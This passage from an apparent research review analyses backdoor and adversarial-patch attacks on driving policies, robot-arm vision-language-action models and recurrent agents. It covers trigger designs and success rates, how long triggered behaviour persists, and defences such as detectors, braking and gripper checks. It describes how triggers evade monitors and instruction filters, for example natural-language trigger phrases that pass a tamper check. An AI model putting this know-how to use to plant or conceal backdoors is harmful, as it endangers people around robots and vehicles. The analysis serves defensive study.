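None of these four studies describes an emergency brake that works independently of the backdoored policy. In the single-lane run, a brake capable of 8 m/s² could have engaged up to 0.86 seconds after the trigger and still prevented the crash. It might not have needed to stop the car, because about 0.2 seconds of much gentler braking would have made the trigger condition false. A system that monitors only the road ahead would help less against Yu and Liu's policies, which can also change lanes into an adjacent car.

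An emergency brake would also have tested whether the car could recover from a wrong action, which none of the four studies did. None of them handed control to a clean policy after one wrong action, or even removed the trigger early. The crashes show that these backdoors can keep a car on course for a collision, but the calculations above suggest that after a single wrong action, the car could usually have braked in time.

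### Changing the route without a crash

Emergency braking does not protect against an attack that never brings the car close to a collision. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used adversarial patches, without a backdoor in the driving models, to redirect simulated cars to a destination of the attacker's choice. A screen on the back of a lead car showed images that biased the steering of the car behind it slightly to the left or right. The lead car monitored the other car's response and changed the image accordingly. The attack succeeded in 34 of 39 attempts on each of two driving models.

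The victims drove smoothly, braking hard less often on average than in normal driving over the same routes, but they failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. Sun and colleagues did not report collisions as a measure. When the lead car switched off its screen at a red light, the victim went back to normal driving. The attack was less reliable on longer routes. Across both models, it succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. Sun and colleagues explain that the victim keeps trying to return to its planned route, so the attacker has to divert it again at every junction.

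A steering error of a few degrees is easy to correct between junctions, but at a junction it can send the car down the wrong road, which steering back into the lane won't undo. In one example, the victim car should have turned left, but the lead car displayed an image that biased the victim's steering about six degrees to the right. Half a second later, the victim had driven straight on and was committed to the wrong road.

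## Robot-arm experiments: forcing the gripper open

Opening the gripper is one of the few triggered actions that could plausibly do lasting damage within a few control steps, because a robot arm can't stop a dropped object from falling. The most direct evidence comes from DropVLA, a backdoor that makes a robot-arm policy release whatever it is holding.

### A red dot and a falling bowl

In *TabVLA*, an early version of the DropVLA paper, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) planted the backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT, an open-source VLA. They tested it in simulation on the LIBERO suite in which an arm picks up a bowl and puts it on a plate. The trigger was a small red dot in the top-left corner of the camera image, the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction, or both. They turned the trigger on once the bowl had been at least 9 centimetres up for 0.02 seconds, and counted the attack as a success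 if the gripper opened within the next 0.05 seconds.

With the dot alone as the trigger, the attack succeeded in 98.67% to 99.83% of runs, depending on how many of the 432 training demonstrations the researchers had altered. Altering just one produced a 98.67% success rate. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies completed 98.50% to 99.17% of their tasks. A policy without the backdoor opened the gripper in 3% to 4% of runs with the trigger present.

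The word alone was less reliable. When the researchers altered 1.25% of the demonstrations, it worked in an average of 67% of runs across three separately trained policies, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. A spread that wide is possible only if the backdoor worked almost every time in two of the policies and almost never in the third.

Changing the dot's size, shape or transparency had almost no effect on the attack's success rate, but moving the dot lowered it. For a policy trained on the dot alone, moving it to the bottom-right corner reduced the rate from 99.5% to 85.5%, and moving it to the centre of the image reduced the rate to 0.5%. For a policy trained on the dot and the word together, the rate was 100% with the dot in the corner and 31% with it in the centre.

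Xu and colleagues present the dot-only tests as a model of a physical mark in the scene, such as a sticker. But software painted the dot at a fixed place in the picture, whereas a real sticker shifts in the picture whenever it or the camera moves. On a real Franka arm, the attack succeeded in only 20% of 200 trials. Sensitivity to the dot's position may explain much of the drop from simulation, although real and simulated arms differ in many other ways.

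### How fast the gripper opened

The reported time between the trigger and the release is only 7 to 9 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues give the control rate as 500 steps per second, which makes the 0.05-second limit 25 steps long. However, LIBERO's simulator calculates the physics at that rate, and the policy acts much less often.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, ran LIBERO with 2-millisecond physics steps, 25 per action. *SAIL* (2025), a study of speeding up robot policies, gives the same 2 milliseconds as the default in robosuite, which LIBERO runs on. *SkillWeaver* (2026), which generates training data for robots, puts LIBERO's default control rate at 20 steps per second. At that rate, a single policy action lasts 0.05 seconds.

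A reaction within one action is hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. OpenVLA-OFT predicts actions in chunks of eight, so it normally receives a new image only every 0.4 seconds. If the trigger appears at a random point in a chunk, the next image should arrive within 0.05 seconds about one time in eight, yet the gripper opened in time in about 99% of runs.

The bowl's height at release, about 15.4 centimetres above the table, is also odd. If the trigger came on after 0.02 seconds above the 9-centimetre mark, and the gripper opened 0.007 seconds later, the arm must have lifted the bowl 6.4 centimetres in 0.027 seconds. That is more than 2 metres per second, an implausible speed for picking up a bowl.

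The researchers may have counted policy actions but converted them to time as if each lasted 2 milliseconds, which would explain both problems. A reaction time of 7 milliseconds would then mean 3.5 actions, which is the average wait for the next image if the trigger starts at a random point in an eight-action chunk. The true reaction time would be about 0.18 seconds, and the limit for success would be 1.25 seconds. The bowl would have risen at 9 centimetres per second, which is a sensible speed.

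Alternatively, the policy may have received a new image as soon as the trigger appeared, or the two heights may refer to different points on the bowl. In any case, the gripper opened in nearly every run, but these figures are weak evidence that a VLA can react to a trigger within one control step.

### One wrong decision, several wrong actions

The trigger lasted more than one step, staying on until the bowl had fallen below 9 centimetres. The policy had also learned in training to keep the gripper open. In the early version of the experiment, Xu and colleagues changed the gripper command from "closed" to "open" in some demonstrations, at every step where the gripper was holding something. In the later version, they changed blocks of eight steps.

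They did this because changing a few isolated steps didn't work. The policy learns whole chunks of actions, and mixing normal and altered commands within a chunk gave it contradictory training examples. This suggests that a backdoor lasting exactly one control step would be hard to plant in such a policy, at least by this method.

Even so, a single wrong decision, made after seeing the red dot in one image, may have been enough to drop the bowl. A bowl released from 15.4 centimetres lands after 0.18 seconds, well before a chunk of eight "open" commands ends. The trigger switches off after 0.11 seconds, when the bowl falls past the 9-centimetre mark.

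Xu and colleagues found that the gripper did not close again once it had opened, so they treat every release as a fall. Their results don't show what would have happened if the gripper had received the "open" command for only one action. By the earlier calculation, an object may slip about a centimetre during a one-step command without falling. These tests did not address whether the policy can then recover and finish the task.

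Their measure would not distinguish between a bowl that landed upright on the plate and one that rolled off the table. The simulator treats objects as rigid, so the bowl could not break.

A task can also fail in simulation because the simulated gripper or objects behave in ways that real ones do not. In RoboLab, another robot benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found objects that stayed stuck to an open gripper. In RoboTwin, they found that the simulator sometimes threw a correctly placed object out of its container at several metres per second. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, a policy without a backdoor failed 44 times, and 40 of those failures included such an error.

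### Choosing how the robot fails

*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that are less conspicuous than an arm suddenly dropping its load in mid-air, because their effects look more like ordinary clumsiness. The trigger is a harmless-looking phrase at the start of the instruction, such as "Based on the task description". Each of four phrases produces a different failure, and one policy can learn all four.

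In two of the failures, the gripper acts too early, closing before it reaches the object or opening before the object reaches its destination. In the other two, the gripper grasps or releases the object at a chosen distance to one side of the correct position.

Liu and colleagues measure success by the position of the hand when the gripper first closes (for the grasping failures) or first opens (for the releasing failures). If $\mathbf{e}$ is that position, $\mathbf{e}_{\text{target}}$ is the position of the object or its destination, and $\Delta$ is the offset that the attacker chose, the attack succeeds when

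$$\|(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{e}_{\text{target}})-\Delta\|_1<0.03.$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean that the errors along the three axes are added together. With distances in metres, the total must be less than 3 centimetres. This is a much more demanding test of control than whether the gripper opened, but it does not measure where the object ended up.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with one adapted from DropVLA, in which the trigger appears in training only during the short stretch of wrong actions. The table gives success rates with OpenVLA-OFT across the four LIBERO suites, and with a different VLA, π0.5, on a real arm that had to move an eggplant or a cup. Each real-arm figure comes from 30 trials.

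| Failure | TrapVLA, LIBERO | TrapVLA, real arm (eggplant, cup) | Adapted DropVLA, LIBERO | Adapted DropVLA, real arm (eggplant, cup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes too early | 87.8–98.6% | 100%, 100% | 21.0–57.1% | 36.7%, 0% |
| Grasps to one side | 91.2–99.0% | 100%, 100% | 55.4–97.4% | 0%, 0% |
| Opens too early | 95.6–99.4% | 93.3%, 96.6% | 1.4–16.4% | 10.0%, 16.7% |
| Releases to one side | 87.2–99.4% | 96.6%, 96.6% | 14.8–98.6% | 13.3%, 43.3% |

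The low figures for opening too early are consistent with the near-perfect results of Xu and colleagues. In the comparison, the phrase was present from the start of the run, and the gripper had to open at a particular place. A policy that opened the gripper right after picking up the object would have failed the comparison but passed the test Xu and colleagues used.

TrapVLA worked almost as well on the real arm as in simulation, unlike the red dot. This is probably because moving the camera doesn't change a phrase in an instruction. The wording doesn't have to be exact either, since replacing one word in each phrase with a synonym lowered success by only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points on average. The comparison with the Franka trials is only rough, because the robots, policies and definitions of success all differed.

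The wrong behaviour can be brief. In one example, Liu and colleagues altered 23 consecutive actions, which would last 1.15 seconds at 20 steps per second, and left the rest of the run unchanged. With standard backdoor training, OpenVLA-OFT opened the gripper too early in the intended way in at most 1.7% of runs. Liu and colleagues explain that most of the actions recorded with the trigger phrase were normal, so the policy learned to ignore it. Their own method trains the policy directly on the difference between its normal and triggered actions. In π0.5, though, standard training with a trigger phrase worked in 95.8% to 100% of runs, so the difficulty of planting a brief wrong action depends heavily on the policy.

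The four failures probably differ a lot in the harm they do. If the gripper closes too early, it usually closes on air, and the object stays on the table. Releasing a cup a few centimetres to one side does damage only near the edge of the table, where the cup can fall. The effect of grasping to one side is harder to predict, because the hand may miss the cup, or pick it up by the rim and drop it several seconds after the triggered action, while every command is normal. Anyone who examined only the commands just before the fall would then find nothing wrong.

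### An alarm after the object has landed

A detector can watch the policy while the robot works and raise an alarm when a backdoor seems to be active. *TMT* does this with two checks on the policy's internal activity. The first tests whether the internal representation of the current image and instruction resembles those from normal runs. The second predicts how that representation will change between two neighbouring layers of the network and measures the prediction error. Either check raises the alarm if its score passes a threshold, which the developers set using normal runs only.

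In the main test, the detector learned from three long LIBERO tasks and then monitored tasks it had not seen. It flagged 73.6% of the runs in which DropVLA's trigger appeared and raised no false alarms in normal runs. Nearly all of this detection performance came from the part that checks layer-to-layer changes. The other part alone flagged only 15.2% of the triggered runs.

Other detectors did much worse in the same comparison. The next best flagged 26% of DropVLA runs, on average 49 policy queries after the trigger. *TrustVLA* (2026) describes a rival defence that finds the trigger in the image and paints over it so the policy can continue its task. As a detector, it flagged 0.4% of the DropVLA runs, and none of its alarms came after the trigger appeared. Yet both TMT and TrustVLA caught every BadVLA run immediately. BadVLA's training deliberately pushes the policy's internal representations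 of normal and triggered images apart, which should make the trigger easy to spot. DropVLA changes one of the seven numbers in an action, and the robot opens its gripper in every normal run.

TMT missed 26.4% of triggered runs. Its scores separated triggered from normal runs almost perfectly, so a lower threshold could have caught nearly all the triggered runs with few false alarms. But an owner has to choose the threshold before seeing an attack, and cannot know how low it can safely go.

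The delay is more serious for an object in mid-air. In runs where TMT raised an alarm, it did so an average of 5.68 policy queries after the trigger. A query is one request to the policy for a new chunk of actions. At 20 actions per second and eight actions per chunk, 5.68 queries take 2.3 seconds. An object dropped at the trigger from less than about 25 metres would land before then.

The time between queries depends on how many actions the robot carries out per query. *SkillWeaver* used five in its LIBERO tests, which would reduce the delay to 1.4 seconds. Even with a new query for every action, the delay would be 0.28 seconds, longer than the 0.18 seconds a bowl takes to fall 15.4 centimetres. When TMT was trained on normal runs of all the tasks, it caught every DropVLA run and the average delay fell to 2.43 queries, which is still about a second at eight actions per query.

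The policy completed 94% of its tasks without the trigger and none with the trigger active. *TMT* reports that the forced openings can lead to repeated failed attempts to grasp the object. In its sample runs, the trigger goes on and off, so the policy may drop the object, return to it and encounter the trigger again. An alarm after two seconds can still prevent a second drop. The 0% success rate reflects repeated triggering, so it isn't evidence that one drop is enough to make the task fail.

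*TMT* also describes a way to remove the backdoor. A frozen copy of the policy chooses actions from normal images, and a second copy learns to take the same actions whether or not the trigger is present. This raised task success under the DropVLA trigger from 0% to 95.5%, slightly above the policy's original success rate without the trigger. But the training needs examples that contain the trigger, so someone has to identify it first. Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change to the image that makes the backdoored policy act differently from a clean one, but their first trials gave no stable results.

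If the trigger is spoken or written, the owner could try filtering the instructions instead. Liu and colleagues tested this with ONION, a tool that deletes words that make a sentence sound unnatural. At its default setting, it removed part of the trigger phrase in 4 of 148 triggered instructions and never removed a whole phrase, while it altered 29 of 37 normal instructions. They also asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whether each instruction had been tampered with, and it judged all 148 triggered instructions to be clean. The trigger phrases are ordinary English, so they are very hard to detect from the instruction alone.

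TMT's tests on a real arm used GoBA, the backdoor that leads the robot to a different goal. The detector caught every triggered run in those tests, but they don't show how quickly it would notice a real gripper opening at the wrong time.

### Checking the command before the gripper opens

Another defence would be to check gripper commands before the robot carries them out, while the object is still in the gripper. This would delay correct releases too, but holding a bowl above its plate for an extra 0.2 seconds does almost no harm. If the gripper has already opened wrongly, closing it 0.2 seconds later is usually too late to catch the object.

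A simple check could keep the gripper closed while the object is more than a few centimetres above a surface. It would have prevented the drops from 15 centimetres. It would also block some normal releases, such as dropping a can into a deep basket, unless the robot could recognise the basket and make an exception. The check would need a height measurement that does not come from the backdoored policy.

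Another possible check is to open the gripper only if the policy commands it in two consecutive queries. With eight-action chunks, this would delay each release by 0.4 seconds, but it would filter out a trigger that is visible in only one image. It would not stop a red dot that stays in view, because the policy would repeat the command. Neither check would catch TrapVLA's sideways grasp, since the harmful command there closes the gripper.

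## Experiments in which malicious behaviour continues after the trigger ends

After a robot arm drops a bowl, its task can fail because the policy is still giving malicious commands, or because the policy is back to normal but can't reach the bowl. A task success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. In a simulator, an experimenter could tell them apart by copying the physical state some time after the trigger has gone and giving the copy to a policy without a backdoor. If both policies choose much the same next action, the backdoored policy is working normally but still has to deal with the dropped bowl. If they choose very different actions, the malicious behaviour probably hasn't ended.

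Malicious behaviour can outlast its trigger if wrong actions are waiting in a queue, or if the policy has a memory that still holds a trace of the trigger. It may also last when the trigger is the pose in which the arm started, although the evidence for that is harder to interpret. (The car on the ring road was a different case, because its own acceleration kept the trigger condition true.)

### Wrong actions already in the queue

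In the earlier cup example, an error of 2 millimetres per action added up to 16 millimetres over an eight-action chunk. If a trigger causes those errors but appears in only one image and is gone 0.05 seconds later, 14 of the 16 millimetres build up after it has disappeared. The next chunk is based on an image without the trigger, so the policy can act normally from then on, but the hand starts that chunk 16 millimetres from where it should be.

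In *SilentDrift*, Xu and colleagues give the general formula for policies whose actions are displacements. If action $i$ contains an error $\delta_i$, then after a chunk of $K$ actions the hand is off course by

$$E=\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i.$$

In the paper's example, an error of 1 millimetre per action adds up to 5 centimetres over a chunk of 50 actions. The total is largest when all the errors point the same way. Eight errors of 2 millimetres in random directions would typically leave the hand about 6 millimetres off. If the policy gave absolute positions instead of displacements, each command would replace the previous one, and the hand would end the chunk only 2 millimetres off.

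Xu and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a robot's hand drift gradually to one side as it nears an object. The trigger was a small red circle that appeared in the image once the hand was within 15 centimetres of the object. Across the four LIBERO suites, a backdoored VLA, VLA-Adapter, completed 95.3% of its tasks without the trigger. The reported attack success rate was 93.2%, meaning that the trigger reduced task completion by that proportion, to about 6%. For π0, another VLA, the attack success rate was 92.7%.

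These results don't show what one triggered chunk does, because the red circle stayed in the image throughout the drift in the altered demonstrations, so the policy learned to drift while the trigger was in view. A comparison of chunk lengths is more informative. The attack worked much better with chunks of four actions than with single actions, and slightly better still with longer chunks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of visual feedback within a chunk. The attack worked poorly when the trigger first appeared 5 centimetres from the object, because too little of the approach remained for the errors to add up.

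They also describe the failure as physically irrevocable by the time the policy observes again. That seems too strong for an error of a few centimetres in free space, because a hand that closes beside a bowl can open and try again unless it has knocked the bowl off the table. Xu and colleagues didn't switch the arm to a clean policy after the drift, so their failure rates combine continued malicious behaviour with poor recovery.

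Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, rebuilt the attack on a smaller VLA, SmolVLA, and measured a success rate of 0% on two sets of recordings from a real arm. They conclude that altering only 2% of the demonstrations did not implant the backdoor. But their main measure uses the first action of a chunk, where a gradual drift is smallest. In a separate statistical test, the triggered actions differed from normal ones by far more than the alarm threshold, so the trigger may have had some effect.

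SmolVLA predicts 50 actions at a time, so a single observation can queue many wrong actions. In backdoor attacks tested on a cube-sorting dataset, an average of 67% or 76% of the actions in a triggered chunk matched the attacker's target, depending on the attack. At 20 actions per second, an arm would take 2.5 seconds to carry out the whole chunk. These were predictions on recorded images, and the same study's demonstration on a physical arm used scripted movements rather than a backdoored policy.

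The controller could end this kind of persistence by observing again sooner and discarding the rest of the old chunk. In the invented example, a new observation after two actions would limit the error to 4 millimetres. If the trigger is still in view, though, the new chunk will be malicious too.

Some controllers request a new chunk at every step and average the overlapping predictions. Xu and colleagues prove that this averaging barely reduces a smooth drift, because neighbouring predictions contain nearly the same error. Their proof doesn't cover a trigger that appears in only one image. Then only one of the eight predictions for each action would contain the 2-millimetre error. If the predictions were weighted equally, each action would be off by a quarter of a millimetre, and the total error would be 2 millimetres instead of 16.

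### A policy that remembers the trigger

A clean image is no guarantee of a normal action if the policy has a memory. Recurrent policies carry a set of numbers from one step to the next. Call it $h_t$ (unrelated to the camera function $h$ used earlier). Then

$$h_t=g(h_{t-1},o_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(o_t,h_t),$$

where $g$ is the learned rule that updates the memory. Two identical clean images can lead to different actions if the memories differ.

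In a simple version, the trigger sets a single number $h$ to 1, and the policy acts maliciously while $h$ is above 0.5. Clean observations neither add to $h$ nor erase it. If $h$ keeps 95% of its value at each step, the malicious behaviour lasts another 13 steps, or 0.65 seconds at 20 steps per second. If it keeps 99%, the behaviour lasts 68 steps, and if it keeps 100%, the behaviour never ends.

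*Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) showed in a grid world that malicious behaviour can continue after the trigger ends. The agent could see only the squares around it and had to reach the top right corner without falling into holes. It used an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores and forgets. After a coloured patch appeared for one step, the agent headed instead for the top left corner, the attacker's target. In grids with holes, it reached that corner in 54.9% to 99.6% of triggered runs, depending on the grid. The lowest figure came from a small grid, where the LSTM's memory may not have settled by the time the patch appeared.

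Yang and colleagues found that some values in the agent's memory shifted after the trigger and stayed shifted. When they changed these values by hand, the agent switched from one destination to the other and still avoided the holes. This is strong evidence that the malicious policy persisted, because nothing in the grid was damaged and the agent could still navigate.

The same memory values could also change without a trigger. In an empty 23-by-23 grid, the backdoored agent always went to the attacker's corner, although no patch had appeared. The values had drifted out of their normal range between steps 23 and 30. In another run they drifted back, which switched the backdoor off.

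### Short triggers in simulated contests

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to simulated bodies with many joints. Two players compete to reach a finish line, to get past a blocker, or to win a sumo match. The trigger is the opponent standing still for a few steps. The victim, which also uses an LSTM, learned to remember the pause and then lose as quickly as possible, before the memory fades. The table gives the victim's win rate for different lengths of pause.

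| Contest | No trigger | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged bodies | 49.9% | 40.9% | 31.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid bodies | 47.1% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 0% | 0% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoid bodies | 49.9% | 27.8% | 19.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Sumo, humanoid bodies | 28.1% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.1% |

Most games in a sample lasted 60 to 70 steps, so a 50-step pause leaves little time for memory to affect the result. The five-step results are better evidence of persistence. Standing still should normally handicap the opponent, yet in all four contests the victim won less often than a normal player facing a normal opponent. Wang and colleagues did not compare the victim with a normal player facing an opponent that pauses.

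A lower win rate didn't always mean more defeats. In the main test of the humanoid race, the trigger cut the victim's wins from 47.1% to 9.9%, but its defeats also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, while ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. The backdoor mostly stopped the victim from winning, but didn't help the opponent reach the finish line.

These contests also can't show how long the malicious policy stayed active. A humanoid that throws itself to the ground within ten steps may lose even if its memory clears immediately afterwards. To measure this, Wang and colleagues would have had to reset the victim's memory at different times after the pause and compare the results.

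### Malicious behaviour with a planned end

*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how long the malicious behaviour lasted, although the policy it tested assigned computing jobs to ten virtual machines and didn't control a robot. The trigger was a pattern across four to six consecutive observations, and no single observation revealed it. The malicious behaviour was meant to last between three and seven steps, depending on the trigger. The policy therefore had to store that the pattern had occurred and roughly how long ago.

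They scored persistence as

$$1-\frac{|D_{\text{planned}}-D_{\text{actual}}|}{D_{\text{planned}}},$$

where $D$ is the duration in steps. The averages were between 93% and 100%. For the trigger with the lowest score, the planned duration was six steps, so the behaviour ended about 0.4 steps too early or too late on average. The attack success rate was between 91% and 100%, with any drop in performance counted as a success.

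After the planned duration of the malicious behaviour, rewards and response times quickly returned to normal. But when two triggers came close together, the second caused longer delays because the effects of the first had not yet cleared. Between the two, the policy was working normally but with a backlog it had created. A robot arm could likewise return to working normally after knocking over a cup, but the cup would stay knocked over, unlike a backlog of jobs, which clears by itself.

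Yu and colleagues kept most durations below ten steps because longer memories need larger networks and more training. They also tried 42 steps with one trigger, which increased the damage.

### Erasing the memory

Resetting the agent's memory $h_t$ would end the malicious behaviour if the trigger has gone. Yang and colleagues suggest monitoring the memory and resetting it when its values become abnormal. They warn that a clean agent may also need long-lasting changes in memory, for example to make a long detour around an obstacle. A reset would erase that information too, so a robot might repeat a step it had already completed. An attacker could also train a second trigger that switches the backdoor off, which would make the malicious behaviour harder to detect while it is happening.

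Retraining is less reliable. Wang and colleagues trained the backdoored agents on another 1,000 normal games. The agents' win rates when the trigger was used then rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three contests and fell by 5 points in the humanoid race.

Another approach overrides the policy's actions without changing its memory. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers in a simulator before the policy is deployed. If an opponent's movements later match a known trigger, it simulates several responses and replaces the policy's action with a safer one. In a humanoid contest, this raised the victim's win rate from 35% to 53%. The policy may still contain a malicious $h_t$, so returning control to it too early could restart the malicious behaviour.

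The memory can also be a written record. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tests a vision-language model that controls a simulated household agent. The model receives only the current image and a text record of the agent's earlier actions and their results. When told to clean a room, the agent may see a knife, which acts as the trigger, and put it on the sofa instead. The malicious plans averaged nine steps after activation, and the attack succeeded in up to 80% of runs. If the knife leaves the agent's view, the record still contains the first steps of the plan, which may be enough for the model to continue it. Deleting the record would remove that cue, along with the history of the agent's legitimate progress.

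### The pose in which the arm starts

The VLAs in the *SilentDrift* experiments have no memory from one chunk of actions to the next. Once the queued actions have run, such a policy can stay malicious only if something in its current input causes it to. The positions of the arm's joints could do this.

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a slightly altered starting pose as the trigger. They imagine a maintenance technician setting the arm to this pose during routine calibration. The policy has learned to respond by making the opposite of each normal movement. They tested the backdoor on a real SO-101, a low-cost arm with six joints, using five models and 100 trials per task. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest results among the five models.

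| Task | Success without the trigger | Failure with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a container | 78.6–96.3% | 91.7–98.3% |
| Open a drawer | 80.3–94.3% | 89.5–97.5% |
| Press a red button | 83.7–96.4% | 90.4–95.3% |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 81.6–97.1% | 92.3–96.4% |
| Push a tennis ball to a target | 82.4–96.2% | 90.2–94.3% |

Guo and colleagues count any failed task as a successful attack, even when the failure leaves nothing to repair. In the run they illustrate for the last task, for example, the arm left the ball almost where it was.

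Whether the trigger lasts throughout the run depends on which pose the policy receives. One of their formulas gives the policy the starting pose $s_0$ along with each new image:

$$a=\pi(\mathbf{T},s_0,\mathbf{I}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{T}$ is the instruction and $\mathbf{I}_t$ the current image. In this version, the trigger stays in the input until the run ends, wherever the arm moves. Another formula replaces $s_0$ with the current pose $s_t$. The trigger then disappears as soon as the arm has moved far enough from its starting pose, and any later malicious behaviour needs another explanation.

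The current pose seems more likely for the real arm, because Guo and colleagues say the deployed model receives joint readings in real time. If so, it isn't clear why more than 90% of runs failed. The failure rates fit two explanations. The first chunk may have moved the arm into a position from which the policy couldn't recover, or the policy may have learned to treat a wide range of nearby poses as triggers.

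Syeda and Elmahallawy avoided this ambiguity by giving the policy the altered starting pose at every step, regardless of the joints' real positions. Their version of State Backdoor produced the attacker's action in 86% of tests on one dataset and 74% on the other. In their set-up the trigger never ends, so these results can't show that the behaviour outlasts it.

They also point out that OpenVLA, one of the five models in the real-arm tests, doesn't take joint positions as a direct input. Guo and colleagues nevertheless report failure rates of 92.1% to 95.4% for it. They may have added that input, or the model may have recognised the pose from the camera image. In the second case, the trigger would last only while the arm looked as it did at the start.

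A simple experiment could test whether the malicious behaviour continues after the arm leaves the trigger pose. The experimenter would start the arm in that pose, let it finish one chunk, then move it by hand to a normal pose without restarting the run. If the next chunk is normal, changing the pose is enough to end the behaviour. If the arm still moves the wrong way, the policy is probably still receiving the original pose, and only a new run from a different pose would help.

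Changing the instruction can also end the behaviour if the attacker has designed the backdoor to allow it. In two of Syeda and Elmahallawy's own attacks, one added word activates the backdoor and another suppresses it, even with the altered pose still in the input. Replacing the first word with the second reduced the rate of matches with the attacker's action from 61–69% to zero. An owner would need to know the suppressing word to use it, and an arm partway through a chunk of queued actions would finish them first.

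Stopping the robot and restarting its software would normally clear a queue and a recurrent memory, but may not help when the trigger is the arm's starting pose. If a technician has changed the arm's home position to that pose, an operator who sends the arm home after a failure will activate the backdoor again.

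## Experiments on recovery after the disturbance ends

Once the trigger has gone, the queue is empty and the policy is choosing normal actions again, it still has to finish the task from wherever the wrong actions left the arm and the cup. The experiments that measure this recovery most directly used adversarial patches, joint faults and ordinary mishaps, not backdoors. Their recovery rates range from almost 100% to zero, depending mostly on how long the disturbance lasted and how the experimenters chose the states to recover from.

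### Taking away an adversarial patch

Wu and colleagues put an adversarial patch into both camera images given to OpenVLA-OFT, an untampered policy, then removed it partway through the run and let the policy continue. When the patch stayed for the whole run, success fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long, a suite of long tasks, and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal. Removing the patch partway shows how much of that harm remains after the patch stops causing new wrong actions.

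For a state $s$ with $H$ steps left before the time limit, they measure

$$R_\pi(s,H)=\Pr(\text{the task succeeds within } H \text{ steps}\mid s,\ \pi,\ \text{no patch}).$$

If the reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, the value V of the state the attack left behind is the probability that the policy finishes the task from there. The policy and the simulator were both deterministic, so this probability was either 0 or 1 for each state, and the recovery rate is the share of states from which the policy finished the task.

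The comparison only works if several runs can start from exactly the same point, and LIBERO's standard saved state is incomplete. It omits the gripper's internal command, the image the policy was about to receive, and some settings for the furniture's position and appearance. Without the gripper command, the first action after a restart could differ by 0.148 on the policy's normalised scale. Once Wu and colleagues also saved the missing items, restarted runs repeated the original actions exactly and ended at the same step with the same result. Estimating V − Q by restarting a simulator requires the same care, because a restart error could be mistaken for an effect of the triggered action.

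They counted time from the attack's onset, defined as the point where the patch clearly began to change the policy's actions. This required two changes in a row that were each larger than 95% of those caused by a random patch. The median onset was at step 10 on LIBERO-Goal, before the arm had done much, and at step 58 on LIBERO-Long.

A low recovery rate after the patch could have dull explanations, so there were three controls. The first was a patch of the same size in the same place with random content, which shows what happens if something merely blocks part of the view. The second, the equal-size control, had no patch. It added a random error to the policy's actions, scaled to match the error that the adversarial patch had caused at the same point in the run:

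$$\eta_t=\rho_t\,\frac{u_t}{m(u_t)},\qquad m(x)=\frac{\|x\|_1}{D}.$$

Here $u_t$ is a random direction, $D$ is how many numbers the action contains, $m$ is the average absolute size of those numbers, and $\rho_t$ is the average absolute error that the patch caused. The third control, fixed-direction, used the same formula but kept one random direction for each whole run, so its errors all pushed the same way and could add up, like the 2-millimetre errors in the cup example.

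| Suite and time after onset | Adversarial patch | Equal-size errors | Fixed-direction errors | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, at onset | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| LIBERO-Long, 0.4 s (one chunk) | 70.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| LIBERO-Long, 0.8 s (two chunks) | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| LIBERO-Long, 2 s (five chunks) | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| LIBERO-Goal, at onset | 96.8% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
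| LIBERO-Goal, 0.4 s (one chunk) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 0.8 s (two chunks) | 75.0% | 95.7% | 92.4% | 96.7% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 2 s (five chunks) | 39.3% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% |

All undisturbed runs succeeded when restarted at the same points with the same number of steps left. More than a fifth of the attacked LIBERO-Long runs could no longer finish even from the onset, presumably because the patch had been in view from the start and its smaller effects had already added up.

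The first chunk after the onset is the closest match here to a single triggered decision. It lowered the recovery rate by about 7 percentage points on LIBERO-Long and 3 on LIBERO-Goal, so the robot usually still recovered after one bad chunk. Between the second and fifth chunks, each further chunk lowered the rate more, by about 10 points on LIBERO-Long and 12 on LIBERO-Goal.

The control errors were as large as the patch's and pushed in one fixed direction for two seconds, but the policy still finished 60 of 69 LIBERO-Long runs. After the adversarial patch, it finished 25. The policy succeeded less often after the patch than after the fixed-direction errors on all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, so the gap doesn't come from one or two fragile tasks.

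Wu and colleagues don't know why the patch's errors do so much more harm. Its successive errors pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.81 on LIBERO-Long, where 1 means identical), but the fixed-direction errors were even more closely aligned and did far less harm. The patch's errors may be worse because they depend on what the arm is doing, for instance by pulling the hand away just as it closes on an object, while an error in a random direction is spread over position, angle and gripper. If so, a backdoor that always pushes the hand to the left may be closer to the fixed-direction control, and one whose action fits the situation may be closer to the patch.

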